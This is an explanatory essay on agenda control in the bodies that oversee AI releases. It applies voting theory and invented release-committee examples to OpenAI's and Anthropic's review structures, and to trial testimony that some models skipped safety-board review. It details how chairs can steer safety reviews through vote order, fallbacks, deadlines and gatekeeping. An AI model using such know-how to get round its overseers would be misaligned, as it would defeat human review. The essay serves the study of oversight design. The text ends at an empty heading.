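# Agenda control and procedural timing in the bodies that oversee AI

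## The bodies that oversee AI and the parts of their procedure

Agenda control is the ability to influence an outcome by choosing the content, order, timing or packaging of decisions. A chair exercises it by putting the budget last in a long meeting, and a minister does so by attaching an unpopular clause to a bill that has to pass. Political scientists developed the theory mainly by studying legislatures, but it applies wherever a group follows a procedure to make decisions. Several such groups now make or review decisions about artificial intelligence (AI): whether a company continues to train a model, whether its staff may use it, whether the public gets access, and with which safeguards.

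### Who reviews decisions about AI

The management of the company that builds the model makes these decisions first. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is an example of a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which tests and safeguards its models need before further training or release. Under it, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes every final decision, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Management can also stop work on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paused the general release of new advanced models that November, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic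 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), which cites an essay by Anthropic's chief executive.

Internal safety boards advise management. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. It then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes others. Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The group cannot stop a release or delay one by withholding its opinion (the framework's word is "filibuster"), because leadership may decide without it. The group does have some control over what gets reviewed, because it makes the final determination when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model.

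A company board can overrule management, and at OpenAI the relevant body is the board's Safety and Security Committee. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, can delay a release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes wider powers, under which the committee may require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair sits on the board of the nonprofit parent but not on the board of the business, and may attend the meetings of both. As we read the framework, however, management's decision stands unless the board reverses it, and much of what the committee knows comes from the managers whose decisions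 it reviews. The chair has a right to any additional safety information that the directors of the business receive, which reduces that dependence somewhat.

Besides its board, Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the trust advises leadership on major decisions about AI risk and can appoint a majority of the board. The trustees hold no equity, and Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of management and investors. In April 2026 Anthropic also authorised the trust to request outside review of the company's Risk Reports and to approve its choice of reviewers. With these powers, the trust would have to rely on advice or the directors it appoints to stop a particular release.

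Outside evaluators are organisations other than the developer that test a model or examine the developer's safety practices. They inform the decision whether to release a model but do not make it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing and fixing that ends with the developer deciding whether to release. The developer also largely decides whether outsiders take part. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, provides only that OpenAI "may" seek input from external experts. Evaluators exert influence mainly by publishing, and some post their reports in full.

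Regulators apply the law to companies, and their powers vary widely. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, spent over a year reviewing OpenAI's corporate restructuring and secured the committee powers described above as a condition of not objecting to it. She had leverage over the company's structure but no vote on any particular model. Drug regulators have a stronger position. In the United States, a company may not market a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

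Legislatures decide who must review AI models, what counts as grounds for blocking one, and what happens if no reviewer acts, but they seldom decide about a single model. Those choices can matter more than any single review. A 2026 dispute concerned a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, the critic Nathan Calvin objected that the bill seemed to set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a company from developing or deploying AI.

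### Persuading people and arranging their choice

In the 1980s the American political scientist William Riker distinguished two ways of winning a decision. One is rhetoric, which changes what people want or believe. He coined the word "heresthetic" for the other, which is arranging the situation so that people whose preferences have not changed choose what the arranger wants. Its devices include controlling the agenda, voting strategically (against an immediate preference, to reach a better final result), and introducing a new dimension, which is a further consideration on which the members line up differently. For example, a panel that is split over how long to test a model may find a majority once the question becomes which customers get it first.

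If a safety committee approves a release because new test results reassured its members, the approval is due to persuasion. It is due to procedure if the same members, with the same views, would have refused under a different order of votes. The distinction is less clear when procedure governs evidence. A short testing period leaves members with fewer findings, so it affects what they believe as well as the choice they face.

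### An invented release committee

In a hypothetical example, a developer's release committee must decide how many more weeks to test a model before release. The committee has three members. The chair wants 1 week, the engineer wants 6 and an outsider wants 10, and each prefers a number closer to their own. A proposal needs two votes to pass.

The engineer is the median member, meaning that as many colleagues want a longer period as want a shorter one. If anyone could propose any number, 6 weeks would win. The engineer and the outsider would vote for it over any shorter period, and the engineer and the chair would vote for it over any longer one.

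If the chair alone controls proposals, the chair becomes the agenda setter, the person or group that decides which proposals a body votes on, and when. The chair makes one offer, which the others cannot amend. What they will accept depends on the fallback outcome, which applies if a proposal fails or the body makes no decision. The engineer votes for an offer *x* only when it is closer to 6 than the fallback *q* is, that is, when |*x* − 6| < |*q* − 6|. The chair picks the acceptable offer nearest to 1.

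| Fallback if the vote fails | Offers the engineer accepts (whole weeks) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks of testing | none | 6 weeks |
| 8 weeks | 5 to 7 | 5 weeks |
| 12 weeks | 1 to 11 | 1 week |
| Immediate release (0 weeks) | 1 to 11 | 1 week |

Everyone's opinions are the same in every row. A fallback of 12 weeks leads to less testing than one of 8, even though it looks more cautious. The engineer dislikes the 12-week fallback so much that almost any offer is an improvement. This result depends on the ban on amendments. If the engineer could move to replace the chair's number with 6, the amendment would pass with the outsider's vote and the chair would lose the advantage.

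Real procedures have the same parts, but less neatly arranged. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists who may propose changes to it: the Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership and five named officers, including the general counsel. OpenAI's legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are required. Material changes then go to the board committee "for oversight". The committee is not on the list of proposers, although the board's general authority presumably allows it to ask for a change. Anthropic's trust is in a similar position with outside reviewers, because the company selects them and the trust approves them.

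Fallbacks are also easy to find. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August 2026, staff who receive a top-priority alert about a model have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. When the Safety Advisory Group gives no opinion, however, management may go ahead. The fallback also affects how people judge legislation. Because Anthropic's draft bill would displace so much state law, thezvi thought it "not clearly superior to passing nothing".

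### The parts of a procedure

The invented chair has many more tools than the wording of one offer. In the order in which a decision might meet them, and with the closely related ones together, they are these:

- Someone has to decide what the committee reviews. The chair could classify an updated model as a minor change that needs no vote.
- With full release, limited release and postponement all available, the chair chooses which two options meet in the first vote. The order can settle the result when majorities run in a circle and no option beats all the others.
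- The chair calls on members to speak. If the chair and the engineer have both spoken confidently for release, the outsider may keep a doubt quiet.
- A deadline fixes how much testing and reading can happen before the vote.
- Delay works through the fallback. By leaving an item off the next agenda, the chair keeps in force whatever applies in the absence of a decision.
- Packaging joins or separates questions. The chair could put the release and a larger safety budget into one motion, so that the outsider cannot have the budget without the release.
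- The timing of evidence determines which results exist when the members vote and which arrive afterwards.
- A standard, a review and a release normally follow one another, and the chair might rearrange them by changing the required test score shortly before the vote, or by giving some customers access while the review is still running.

The last item is hard to police because release is rarely a single event. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides its safeguards among research, internal deployment and external deployment. A review before public release may therefore concern a model that the company's staff already use.

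### Why agenda control is needed, and what timing can prove

A body with no agenda control may never decide anything. If all three members of the invented committee could propose new amendments without limit, a member who expected to lose could keep the meeting going until the others gave up. Someone also has to sort the questions that deserve a meeting from the many small changes a developer makes to its models. OpenAI's rule against filibusters has a reasonable defence, since without it an advisory group could block a release by never finishing its advice. The same framework provides a fast track for a risk that develops suddenly, which is also a form of agenda control because it moves one item ahead of the others. The important questions for oversight are who holds this control and whether the other members can override it.

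Readers can also mistake an effect of timing for a deliberate plan. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its public release. It received four, according to a SecureBio disclosure reported by NPR, and reduced the scope of its assessment. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more. This is good evidence that the evaluation was short, but it does not show whether a longer one would have changed OpenAI's decision or why SecureBio lost the fifth day.

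Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributes the rush in such evaluations to the companies' bargaining power. He may well be right, but a crowded launch calendar or a model that was ready late would produce the same four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. If short notice is that common, habit is at least as plausible an explanation as an attempt to hinder one reviewer. Showing intent would take more specific evidence, such as a message in which the scheduler expects an unwelcome finding, or a record of critical reviewers regularly getting less time than friendly ones. A guaranteed minimum review period would help whether or not the short notice was deliberate, and nobody would need to prove a motive to adopt one.

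## The order in which options are put to a vote

In AD 105 the Roman consul Afranius Dexter died violently. Nobody knew whether his household had killed him or, if so, whether he had ordered it. The Senate had to decide what to do with his freedmen (former slaves) and split three ways. Pliny the Younger proposed releasing them after questioning, another senator proposed banishing them to an island, and a third wanted them executed. Pliny described the dispute in a letter to the jurist Aristo, which Roman Letters publishes in English.

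The senators who favored banishment sat with those who favored execution, planning to defeat release with their combined numbers and settle their own disagreement afterwards. Pliny demanded a separate count for each of the three proposals, and got it. The senator who had proposed execution then dropped his proposal and joined the supporters of banishment, and his own supporters followed him.

Pliny gives no numbers. As an illustration, Whitton (2010), in *Pliny, Epistles 8.14*, suggests 45 per cent for release, 25 for banishment and 30 for execution. On those figures release wins a three-way count, but it loses by 55 to 45 if the supporters of execution join those of banishment. Whitton concludes that banishment won, though the historian Richard Talbert found the letter unclear on the point. If Whitton is right, Pliny won the argument about procedure but lost the vote, because the proposer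 of execution foresaw the result of a three-way count and moved to banishment. In the English translation, however, more senators favour release than the other two proposals combined. In that case release would have won under any procedure, and the proposer of execution would have gained nothing by moving.

McLean (2019), in *Precursors to Public Choice*, counts Pliny among the first theorists of social choice, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision. Pliny's case also shows that the order of votes can matter even when one option would beat each of the others in a two-way vote. On Whitton's figures, banishment would beat release by 55 to 45. It would also beat execution by 70 to 30 if the senators who favoured release preferred banishment to execution. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, describe two procedures that treat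 such an option very differently.

Under the amendment procedure, which the British Parliament and the US Congress use, members choose between the first two options on the list, then between the winner and the next option, until one remains. Honest voters would choose banishment whatever the order. Under the successive procedure, which Germany, France and Spain use, members vote on the options one at a time. They accept an option only if a majority prefers it to everything still on the list, and otherwise they drop it for good. If banishment came first, only 25 per cent would accept it. Release would then beat execution, provided that enough of banishment's supporters preferred release. Under this procedure, an option that beats every rival is sure to win only if it is in one of the last two places, so whoever writes the list can defeat it by putting it early.

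### Majority cycles

Under the amendment procedure, the order of votes can change the result of honest voting only when no option beats all the others. That happens in a majority cycle, where a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Suppose the release committee from the previous section now has a chair who makes every proposal but does not vote. The voting members are the outsider, the engineer and a lawyer. They can release the model to everyone, release it to selected business customers, let only the company's staff use it, or postpone any use. The pattern of preferences below comes from *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), which uses abstract options.

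| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair (no vote) | Full release | Customer release | Staff use | Postponement |
| Outsider | Postponement | Full release | Customer release | Staff use |
| Engineer | Customer release | Staff use | Postponement | Full release |
| Lawyer | Staff use | Postponement | Full release | Customer release |

The outsider wants more testing, but if the company is going to use the model at all, the outsider would rather let the public examine it. The lawyer expects customers left out of selective access to complain.

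Staff use beats postponement by two votes to one. Customer release beats staff use by the same margin, and full release beats customer release. Yet all three members prefer postponement to full release.

Postponement is the fallback. If the members simply vote for whichever of two options they like better, the chair can propose staff use, then customer release, then full release. The engineer and the lawyer pass staff use, the outsider and the engineer replace it with customer release, and the outsider and the lawyer replace that with full release. These three majority votes leave the committee with a result that every member likes less than postponement.

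In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that a chair can usually lead voters from any policy to any other through a series of majority votes. His proof assumes that policies vary in two or more numerical respects, that each voter prefers whatever policy is nearest to a personal ideal, and that voters do not look ahead. The exceptions are special cases in which one policy beats all the others.

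For example, a committee might set both the number of weeks of testing and the number of early customers. Member A wants 4 weeks and 4,000 customers, B wants 8 weeks and 4,000, and C wants 6 weeks and 7,000. The current plan is 6 weeks and 5,000.

| Proposal | Members who vote for it |
|---|---|
| 6 weeks, 4 thousand customers | A and B |
| 8 weeks, 5 thousand customers | B and C |
| 4 weeks, 8 thousand customers | A and C |

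Each proposal moves the plan closer to two members' ideals, with distance measured in a straight line and a week counting the same as a thousand customers. After three votes, the plan has more customers than any member wants and is further from all three members' ideals than it was at the start.

### Members who look ahead

McKelvey assumed that voters judge each proposal as if it were the last. In 1984 Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed that a chair who has to fix the whole list of proposals before the first vote has less control when voters consider where each proposal will finally lead.

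Suppose the chair of the release committee announces the same list as before: staff use, customer release, full release. In the last vote, full release would beat customer release but lose to staff use. Accepting customer release would therefore lead to full release, so once staff use has passed, the engineer and the lawyer vote customer release down and the committee stops at staff use.

The chair does better with a shorter list, in which the committee votes on customer release first and staff use second. If customer release passes, it then beats staff use. If it fails, staff use beats postponement. The first vote is therefore a choice between customer release and staff use, and the outsider and the engineer choose customer release. The outsider prefers postponement, but the committee will not keep it in either case.

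No fixed list gets this chair full release. Under Shepsle and Weingast's limit, she cannot reach an option that the fallback "covers." Option A covers option B if a majority prefers A to B and every option that beats A also beats B. Postponement covers full release because all three members prefer postponement, and the only option that beats it, staff use, also beats full release. So the chair can move from the fallback only to an option that beats it or that beats something that beats it.

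### A chair who chooses each proposal after the last vote

Many chairs do not have to fix a list of proposals in advance. Ali and colleagues study a chair who sees the result of each vote before making the next proposal. This gives her flexibility, but she cannot commit to a later proposal that she would no longer want to make when the time came. In the example, the flexibility still lets her prevail over even members who look ahead perfectly.

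The analysis works backwards from the last round, in which the chair offers the option she likes best among those that a majority prefers to the current fallback. If the fallback is postponement, she can get staff use. If it is staff use, she can get customer release, and if it is customer release, she can get full release. A single-round meeting that starts with postponement as the fallback therefore ends at staff use.

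With two rounds, the members know what the chair will do in the second. If they reject staff use in the first round, postponement remains in place and the second round produces staff use anyway. If they accept it, the second round produces customer release. The outsider and the engineer prefer customer release to staff use, so they vote yes in the first round and the meeting ends with customer release.

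With three rounds the meeting ends at full release:

| Round | Fallback at the start | Proposal | Final result if it passes | Final result if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Postponement | Staff use | Full release | Customer release |
| 2 | Staff use | Customer release | Full release | Customer release |
| 3 | Customer release | Full release | Full release | Customer release |

In every round, the members are in effect choosing between full release and customer release. The outsider and the lawyer prefer full release, so they vote yes each time. The chair could even propose full release at the start and win. The outsider and the lawyer would both rather postpone, but voting no would lead to customer release, which they like less than full release.

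This procedure differs from the fixed list in what the chair can offer after a refusal. If the members turn down customer release in the second round, a chair with a fixed list must offer full release next, which loses to staff use. A chair who is free to choose offers customer release again, and this time it passes, so refusing it in the second round no longer protects staff use.

The working-paper version of the study, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), states the general theorem for any finite set of options, provided nobody is indifferent between any two of them. The number of rounds must be at least the number of options minus one. The chair then obtains her favourite option, whatever the fallback, if and only if each other option has an alternative that both she and a majority of the members prefer.

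The proof follows the example. φ(*p*) denotes the option the chair likes best among *p* and everything a majority prefers to *p*. With *T* rounds and a fallback of *q*, the result is φ applied *T* times to *q*. Each application either gives an option the chair likes better or leaves the option unchanged. When the condition holds, only her favourite is left unchanged.

When members judge policies by their distance from an ideal, the condition almost always holds if there are three or more numerical dimensions and usually fails if there is only one. In the previous section's committee, which was deciding only the number of weeks, extra rounds would not have helped the chair, because a fallback of 8 weeks would still have led to 5. A chair in that position has a reason to attach other questions to the first, as described in a later section on bundling.

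The theorem holds even if the members nearly agree with one another and the chair stands far from all of them, which is hard to believe of real meetings. Members of a real committee like that would probably talk between votes and agree to reject the chair's proposals. The model does not allow binding promises to do this, and there is some reason for leaving them out. If the three members agreed to reject everything, they would keep postponement, which all of them prefer to full release. But in the last round the engineer and the lawyer would both gain by breaking the agreement and voting for staff use. The theorem is better evidence that foresight alone does not protect a committee than that chairs usually get everything they want.

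### Why the chair needs a last round

The chair's success also depends on the meeting having a fixed end. Ali and colleagues compare their result with a model by Anesi and Seidmann in which the chair can keep making proposals indefinitely, and the meeting ends only when the members reject a proposal or the chair proposes the option already in place.

Starting from postponement, the same committee now stops at staff use. The members accept staff use because they know they can keep it from being replaced. If they then accepted customer release, the chair could propose full release next, and it would pass. The engineer and the lawyer prefer staff use to full release, so they vote against customer release. The chair would settle for customer release, but she has no way to commit to stopping there. When the number of rounds is fixed, an option that passes in the last round is final, so the members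 can accept it without fearing a further proposal.

A chair therefore does best with several rounds and a definite end. Extra rounds never hurt her if the end is fixed, but an open-ended process is never better for her than a single round. Ali and colleagues infer that a chair may benefit from creating a deadline where none exists, for example by creating a crisis to make the matter seem urgent. The members do not need to know the deadline from the start, as long as they learn of it enough rounds ahead. A later section covers how deadlines affect the review itself, where most of the evidence comes from drug regulation.

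The outcome also depends on who can end the meeting. If a majority of the release committee could close the meeting after any vote, the engineer and the lawyer would accept staff use and then close it before the chair could propose anything else.

Decisions about AI models can resemble either version. A launch date gives a committee a last round, but a company can also widen access months after a limited release. A committee member who expects this has reason to treat the limited release as a step towards the full one. An engineer who sincerely favours customer release might vote against it because it could lead to full release.

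### A flying club and a laboratory test

In the 1970s Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose a fleet of aircraft. Preliminary discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about the rest. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Levine and Plott had preferences of their own and an opportunity to shape the agenda. *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (Levine and Plott, 1977) discusses agenda influence, and *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) reports their experimental tests of it.

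A meeting can hardly compare several hundred fleets in pairs. In the process Plott and Levine studied, members vote between sets of options, which narrows the field much faster. The release committee example shows why the chair's division of the options matters. Suppose each member votes for the set containing their favorite remaining option.

If the chair first asks whether anyone should use the model, the engineer and the lawyer say yes, and postponement drops out. The chair then asks whether anyone outside the company should have access. The outsider, whose best remaining option is full release, joins the engineer in saying yes. Full release then beats customer release.

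If the chair begins with access for outsiders, the outsider and the lawyer vote no, because their favourites are postponement and staff use. Staff use then beats postponement. A chair could choose either opening question without arousing suspicion, since both are reasonable.

The result also depends on how members choose between sets of options. If each member voted against the set containing their least favourite option, all three would choose postponement as soon as the chair asked whether anyone should use the model. Plott and Levine allowed for this variation by assuming that each person follows one of several decision rules with some probability.

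They concluded from their experimental results that "the club decision cannot be dismissed as accidental". The experiments matter more here than the election itself, because a single meeting cannot show what the club would have chosen under another agenda, and the people who studied it had wanted a say in its outcome. Their general claim was only that controlling the agenda could by itself control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", and *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* acknowledges that the boundaries of that range were not yet known.

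Divided agendas also make Shepsle and Weingast's result less reassuring. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, points out that such work assumes amendment agendas, while Congress and its committees often use other types. When the analysis includes every type that common parliamentary practice allows, the agenda has more influence on the outcome, even if members vote strategically.

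### How far the theory reaches

A change in membership that looks favourable to the chair can take away her power. Suppose the lawyer is replaced by a sales director who ranks customer release first, then full release, staff use and postponement. Customer release now beats every other option, because the engineer and the sales director both rank it first. The theorem's condition fails, since no majority will move from customer release to the chair's favourite. She ends with customer release however many rounds she has, although she got full release when the more cautious lawyer was on the committee.

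In the other example that Ali and colleagues work through, the sales director is present and a fixed list would help the chair. The chair commits to proposing full release and then staff use. If members refuse full release, they will get staff use, and the outsider and the sales director both prefer full release to that. Customer release, which would beat either proposal, never comes to a vote. Without the commitment, the plan fails because members know that if postponement survived the opening vote, the chair would rather propose customer release than staff use. Requiring a chair to fix the agenda in advance can therefore restrain or strengthen her, depending on who sits on the committee.

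Critics of this theory, among them the political scientist Gerry Mackie, argue that majority cycles are rare in practice. As a rough benchmark, if three members rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings form a cycle, or about 6 per cent. Cycles are more likely when there are more options and less likely when members share a way of judging the options, and real colleagues do not form their opinions at random. In the release committee, the cycle arises because the outsider ranks postponement first but staff use, the next most cautious option, last. If the outsider ranked the options by caution alone, staff use would beat every rival and the cycle would disappear.

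Data from actual votes partly support the critics. Bredereck and colleagues took such data, assumed honest voting, and checked whether a different order could have made another option win. They found successful agenda control to be "very rare". For the amendment procedure, this suggests that one option usually beat each of the others. But they tested only whether a chair could change the result by reordering a given set of options. McKelvey's chair can also write new options, which gives her far more sequences of votes to choose from.

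Whether members look ahead is also uncertain. Bredereck and colleagues cite Enelow and Koehler, who found strategic voting in Congress, and Rasch, who reported that it very rarely succeeds in the Norwegian parliament. Ali and colleagues cite evidence about chairs from Berry and Fowler, who found that the chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence on policy, and from Fouirnaies, who found that interest groups give more campaign money to legislators with procedural authority. Both findings fit the theory, but committee chairs can also block bills and trade favours, so neither finding shows how much of their influence comes from the order of votes.

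Many boards face a single yes-or-no question, such as whether to approve one finished release plan from management, so there is no order of votes to control. The order of decisions may still have mattered earlier, when managers chose that plan from several. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group chooses among more than two recommendations, so its members' majority preferences could in principle form a cycle. But its chair and the company's leadership can each decide without a vote of the group, so neither needs to control the order of votes to get the result they prefer.

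## Deciding what the body gets to review

When a board votes once on one finished plan, whoever wrote the plan has already made most of the choices. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies this situation in local government. For example, a school superintendent proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. Nobody can put a rival budget on the ballot, and if the proposal fails, the district gets a fallback budget that the law fixed in advance. The paper assumes that the official wants to spend as much as residents will approve. This need not be selfish, since a superintendent may sincerely believe that the town needs better schools.

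They found that the official can get more when the fallback, which takes effect if the proposal fails, is worse for the voters. The same logic applies to any quantity a committee votes on, including weeks of testing.

### One offer and no amendments

Suppose the release committee from the first section is deciding how many weeks outsiders may test a model before release. The chair now wants 2 weeks, the engineer 8 and the outsider 14. As before, two votes pass a proposal, and the chair makes a single offer that nobody can amend. The engineer, again the median member, now accepts any offer at least as close to 8 as the fallback is. (Romer and Rosenthal let an indifferent voter say yes. In the first section such a voter said no, which matters only for ties.)

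If the fallback is 12 weeks, the engineer accepts anything from 4 to 12, so the chair proposes 4. If it is 20 weeks, the engineer accepts anything from 0 to 20, and the chair gets the 2 weeks she wants. If it is 5 weeks, the engineer accepts only 5 to 11. The chair wants fewer than 5, which the engineer would reject, so she proposes nothing and the fallback of 5 weeks stands.

For a chair who wants less testing than the median member, the general rule is

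result = max(*c*, *m* − |*q* − *m*|),

where *c* is the chair's favourite number, *m* the median member's and *q* the fallback. The result is as far from the median member's favourite as the fallback is, but on the chair's side, unless she reaches her own favourite first. Fallbacks of 5 and 11 weeks therefore both lead to 5 weeks of testing.

The more the engineer dislikes the fallback, the more testing the engineer will give up to avoid it. If the fallback is 5 weeks of testing, the chair gains nothing from her right to propose. If the fallback is 12 weeks, she can use that right to cut testing by 8 weeks, and if it is 20 weeks, by 18.

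Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the point with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the new one that voters will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a plan larger than any of them wants. The example also shows that the median voter is not always decisive. How much a voter dislikes the old bridge does not necessarily predict how much that voter wants to spend on a new one, so the voter whose support the department needs can change with the condition of the bridge.

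The same reasoning made them doubt a reform Congress was considering in the 1970s, which would have required federal programmes to obtain new budget authority at least every five years. Its supporters wanted to eliminate wasteful programmes. But if most members want a programme to continue, they may accept a larger budget than they would otherwise have approved, because rejecting it would leave the programme with no funding.

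### Keeping a matter off the agenda

The chair who leaves the 5-week fallback in place is gatekeeping, which means keeping a matter from the body that would decide it. A chair can have this power without the power to make an offer that nobody can amend. If only the chair can put the question on the agenda, but the members can amend anything that reaches them, 8 weeks wins whenever she raises the question, because the engineer has a majority for 8 weeks against any other number. She therefore raises it only if she prefers 8 weeks to the fallback.

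| Fallback | Result if members cannot amend | Result if members can amend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 weeks | 2 weeks | 0 weeks (chair keeps the question off the agenda) |
| 5 weeks | 5 weeks | 5 weeks (chair keeps the question off the agenda) |
| 12 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 20 weeks | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |

The right to amend protects the members well when the chair needs something from them, but it does not help when she can live with the fallback. In the first row it even does harm. All three members prefer 2 weeks of testing to none, but the chair does not raise the subject because the others would amend her 2 weeks to 8. With a chair like this, the members need a way to put the question on the agenda themselves.

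Which side benefits from gatekeeping depends on whether staff may release a model that nobody has reviewed. If they may, a manager who wants a quick release can choose not to submit the model. If they may not, the manager has to submit it, and the reviewers can hold up the release by refusing to take the case.

### School budgets in Oregon

Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing their model on school districts in Oregon, which needed voters' approval to spend more than a limit set by state law. If voters rejected a budget, the district had to stay within that limit. The law based the limit on a figure related to the district's spending in 1916 and raised it by 6 per cent a year. In many districts the figure was zero. Oregon was a good place for a test because the limits varied for historical reasons, so the officials who proposed the budgets had not chosen them.

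In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) examined 111 districts' budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated that schools could not operate on a fallback below about $211 per student. Districts just below that threshold proposed spending 14.3 per cent more than districts just above it. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4 to 25 per cent, so the effect was probably real but its size is uncertain. Closure was a credible threat, since some districts had to shut their schools for several months after voters rejected the budget.

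Above the threshold, the simple model predicts that a higher fallback will lead to lower proposals, but the estimates show proposals rising somewhat with the fallback. A version of the theory in which officials are unsure who will vote allows for either direction, so this part of the data neither contradicts nor supports it.

The voters' beliefs about the fallback also mattered. State aid averaged about $229 per student, enough to put nearly every district above the threshold if voters had counted it. Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters behaved almost as if the aid did not exist, so in many districts they feared a fallback worse than the real one. A chair could benefit in the same way if committee members overestimated the harm of rejecting her proposal.

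Oregon's officials could also hold another vote if a budget failed. Voters passed the budget on the first vote in 69 districts, on the second in 25, on the third in 13 and on the fourth in 4. After losing the first vote, officials in 16 of the 42 remaining districts proposed the same budget again, and in three they asked for slightly more. Only ten districts cut the proposal by more than 2 per cent. Ladha and colleagues suggest that the prospect of closed schools brought out more supporters and changed some opponents' minds. A committee that votes no may likewise see much the same proposal again at its next meeting.

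Better evidence came when Oregon changed the fallback. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose budget failed could still spend at least as many dollars as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback, although officials still wrote the only proposal on the ballot.

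The model seems to fit large districts better than small ones. *Political Markets, Property-Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (1996) reports that large Oregon districts used low fallbacks between 1981 and 1986 to obtain more than the median voter wanted to spend. In 544 New York districts, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found that large districts behaved more like budget maximisers, while proposals in small ones were closer to the median voter's wishes. One possible reason is that people in a small district know the officials and can argue with them before the vote. If so, the model may overstate the power of a chair on a committee of three, because the other members also know the chair and can argue before the vote.

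### OpenAI's two boards in 2022 and 2023

In Oregon, everyone at least knew there was a budget to vote on. At OpenAI, according to several people who worked there or sat on its board, some models never reached the Deployment Safety Board, the internal body that reviewed new models before release, and the company's directors did not always know it. The nonprofit's board of directors stood above management and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. It did so in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and he returned within days.

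Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company and Altman in 2024, claiming they had betrayed its nonprofit mission. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, former directors and staff testified about whether and how models had come before the two boards.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* calls this deployment one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman. It also reports that Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk but wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents as its technology became more powerful.

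Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, said in a video deposition that Sam Altman had once told her and the other directors that three variants of ChatGPT had been through the Deployment Safety Board. According to Courthouse News's report of her testimony, only one had.

Mira Murati testified that, when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Sam Altman told her the company's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

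It is not entirely clear which model this was. Peters and Harrison Dupré do not name it. Some coverage of McCauley's testimony says the claim about the lawyers concerned the launch in India of GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, but TechCrunch describes the model in India as a version of GPT-4. Reporters may have combined two episodes, Microsoft's deployment in India and a claim about GPT-4 Turbo. It would be unsafe to treat the two episodes as a single event, or to count each report as another case of a model that skipped review.

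OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without communicating with its board first, according to testimony by Shivon Zilis, then a director. She said this had left the board extremely concerned, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among*. A board cannot ask to delay a launch it does not know about, whatever its formal powers.

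Romer and Rosenthal's model leaves out this kind of gatekeeping because its voters always know what the proposal is. OpenAI's directors could discuss any AI model without permission, but if they believed that the safety board had already approved all three variants, they had little reason to ask about them. Wrong information can therefore keep a question off the agenda of a body that is free to raise it. The directors could avoid this only by finding other sources of information. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, said in his deposition that independent directors had asked him to collect screenshots to support the concerns he had discussed with them.

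### What the testimony establishes

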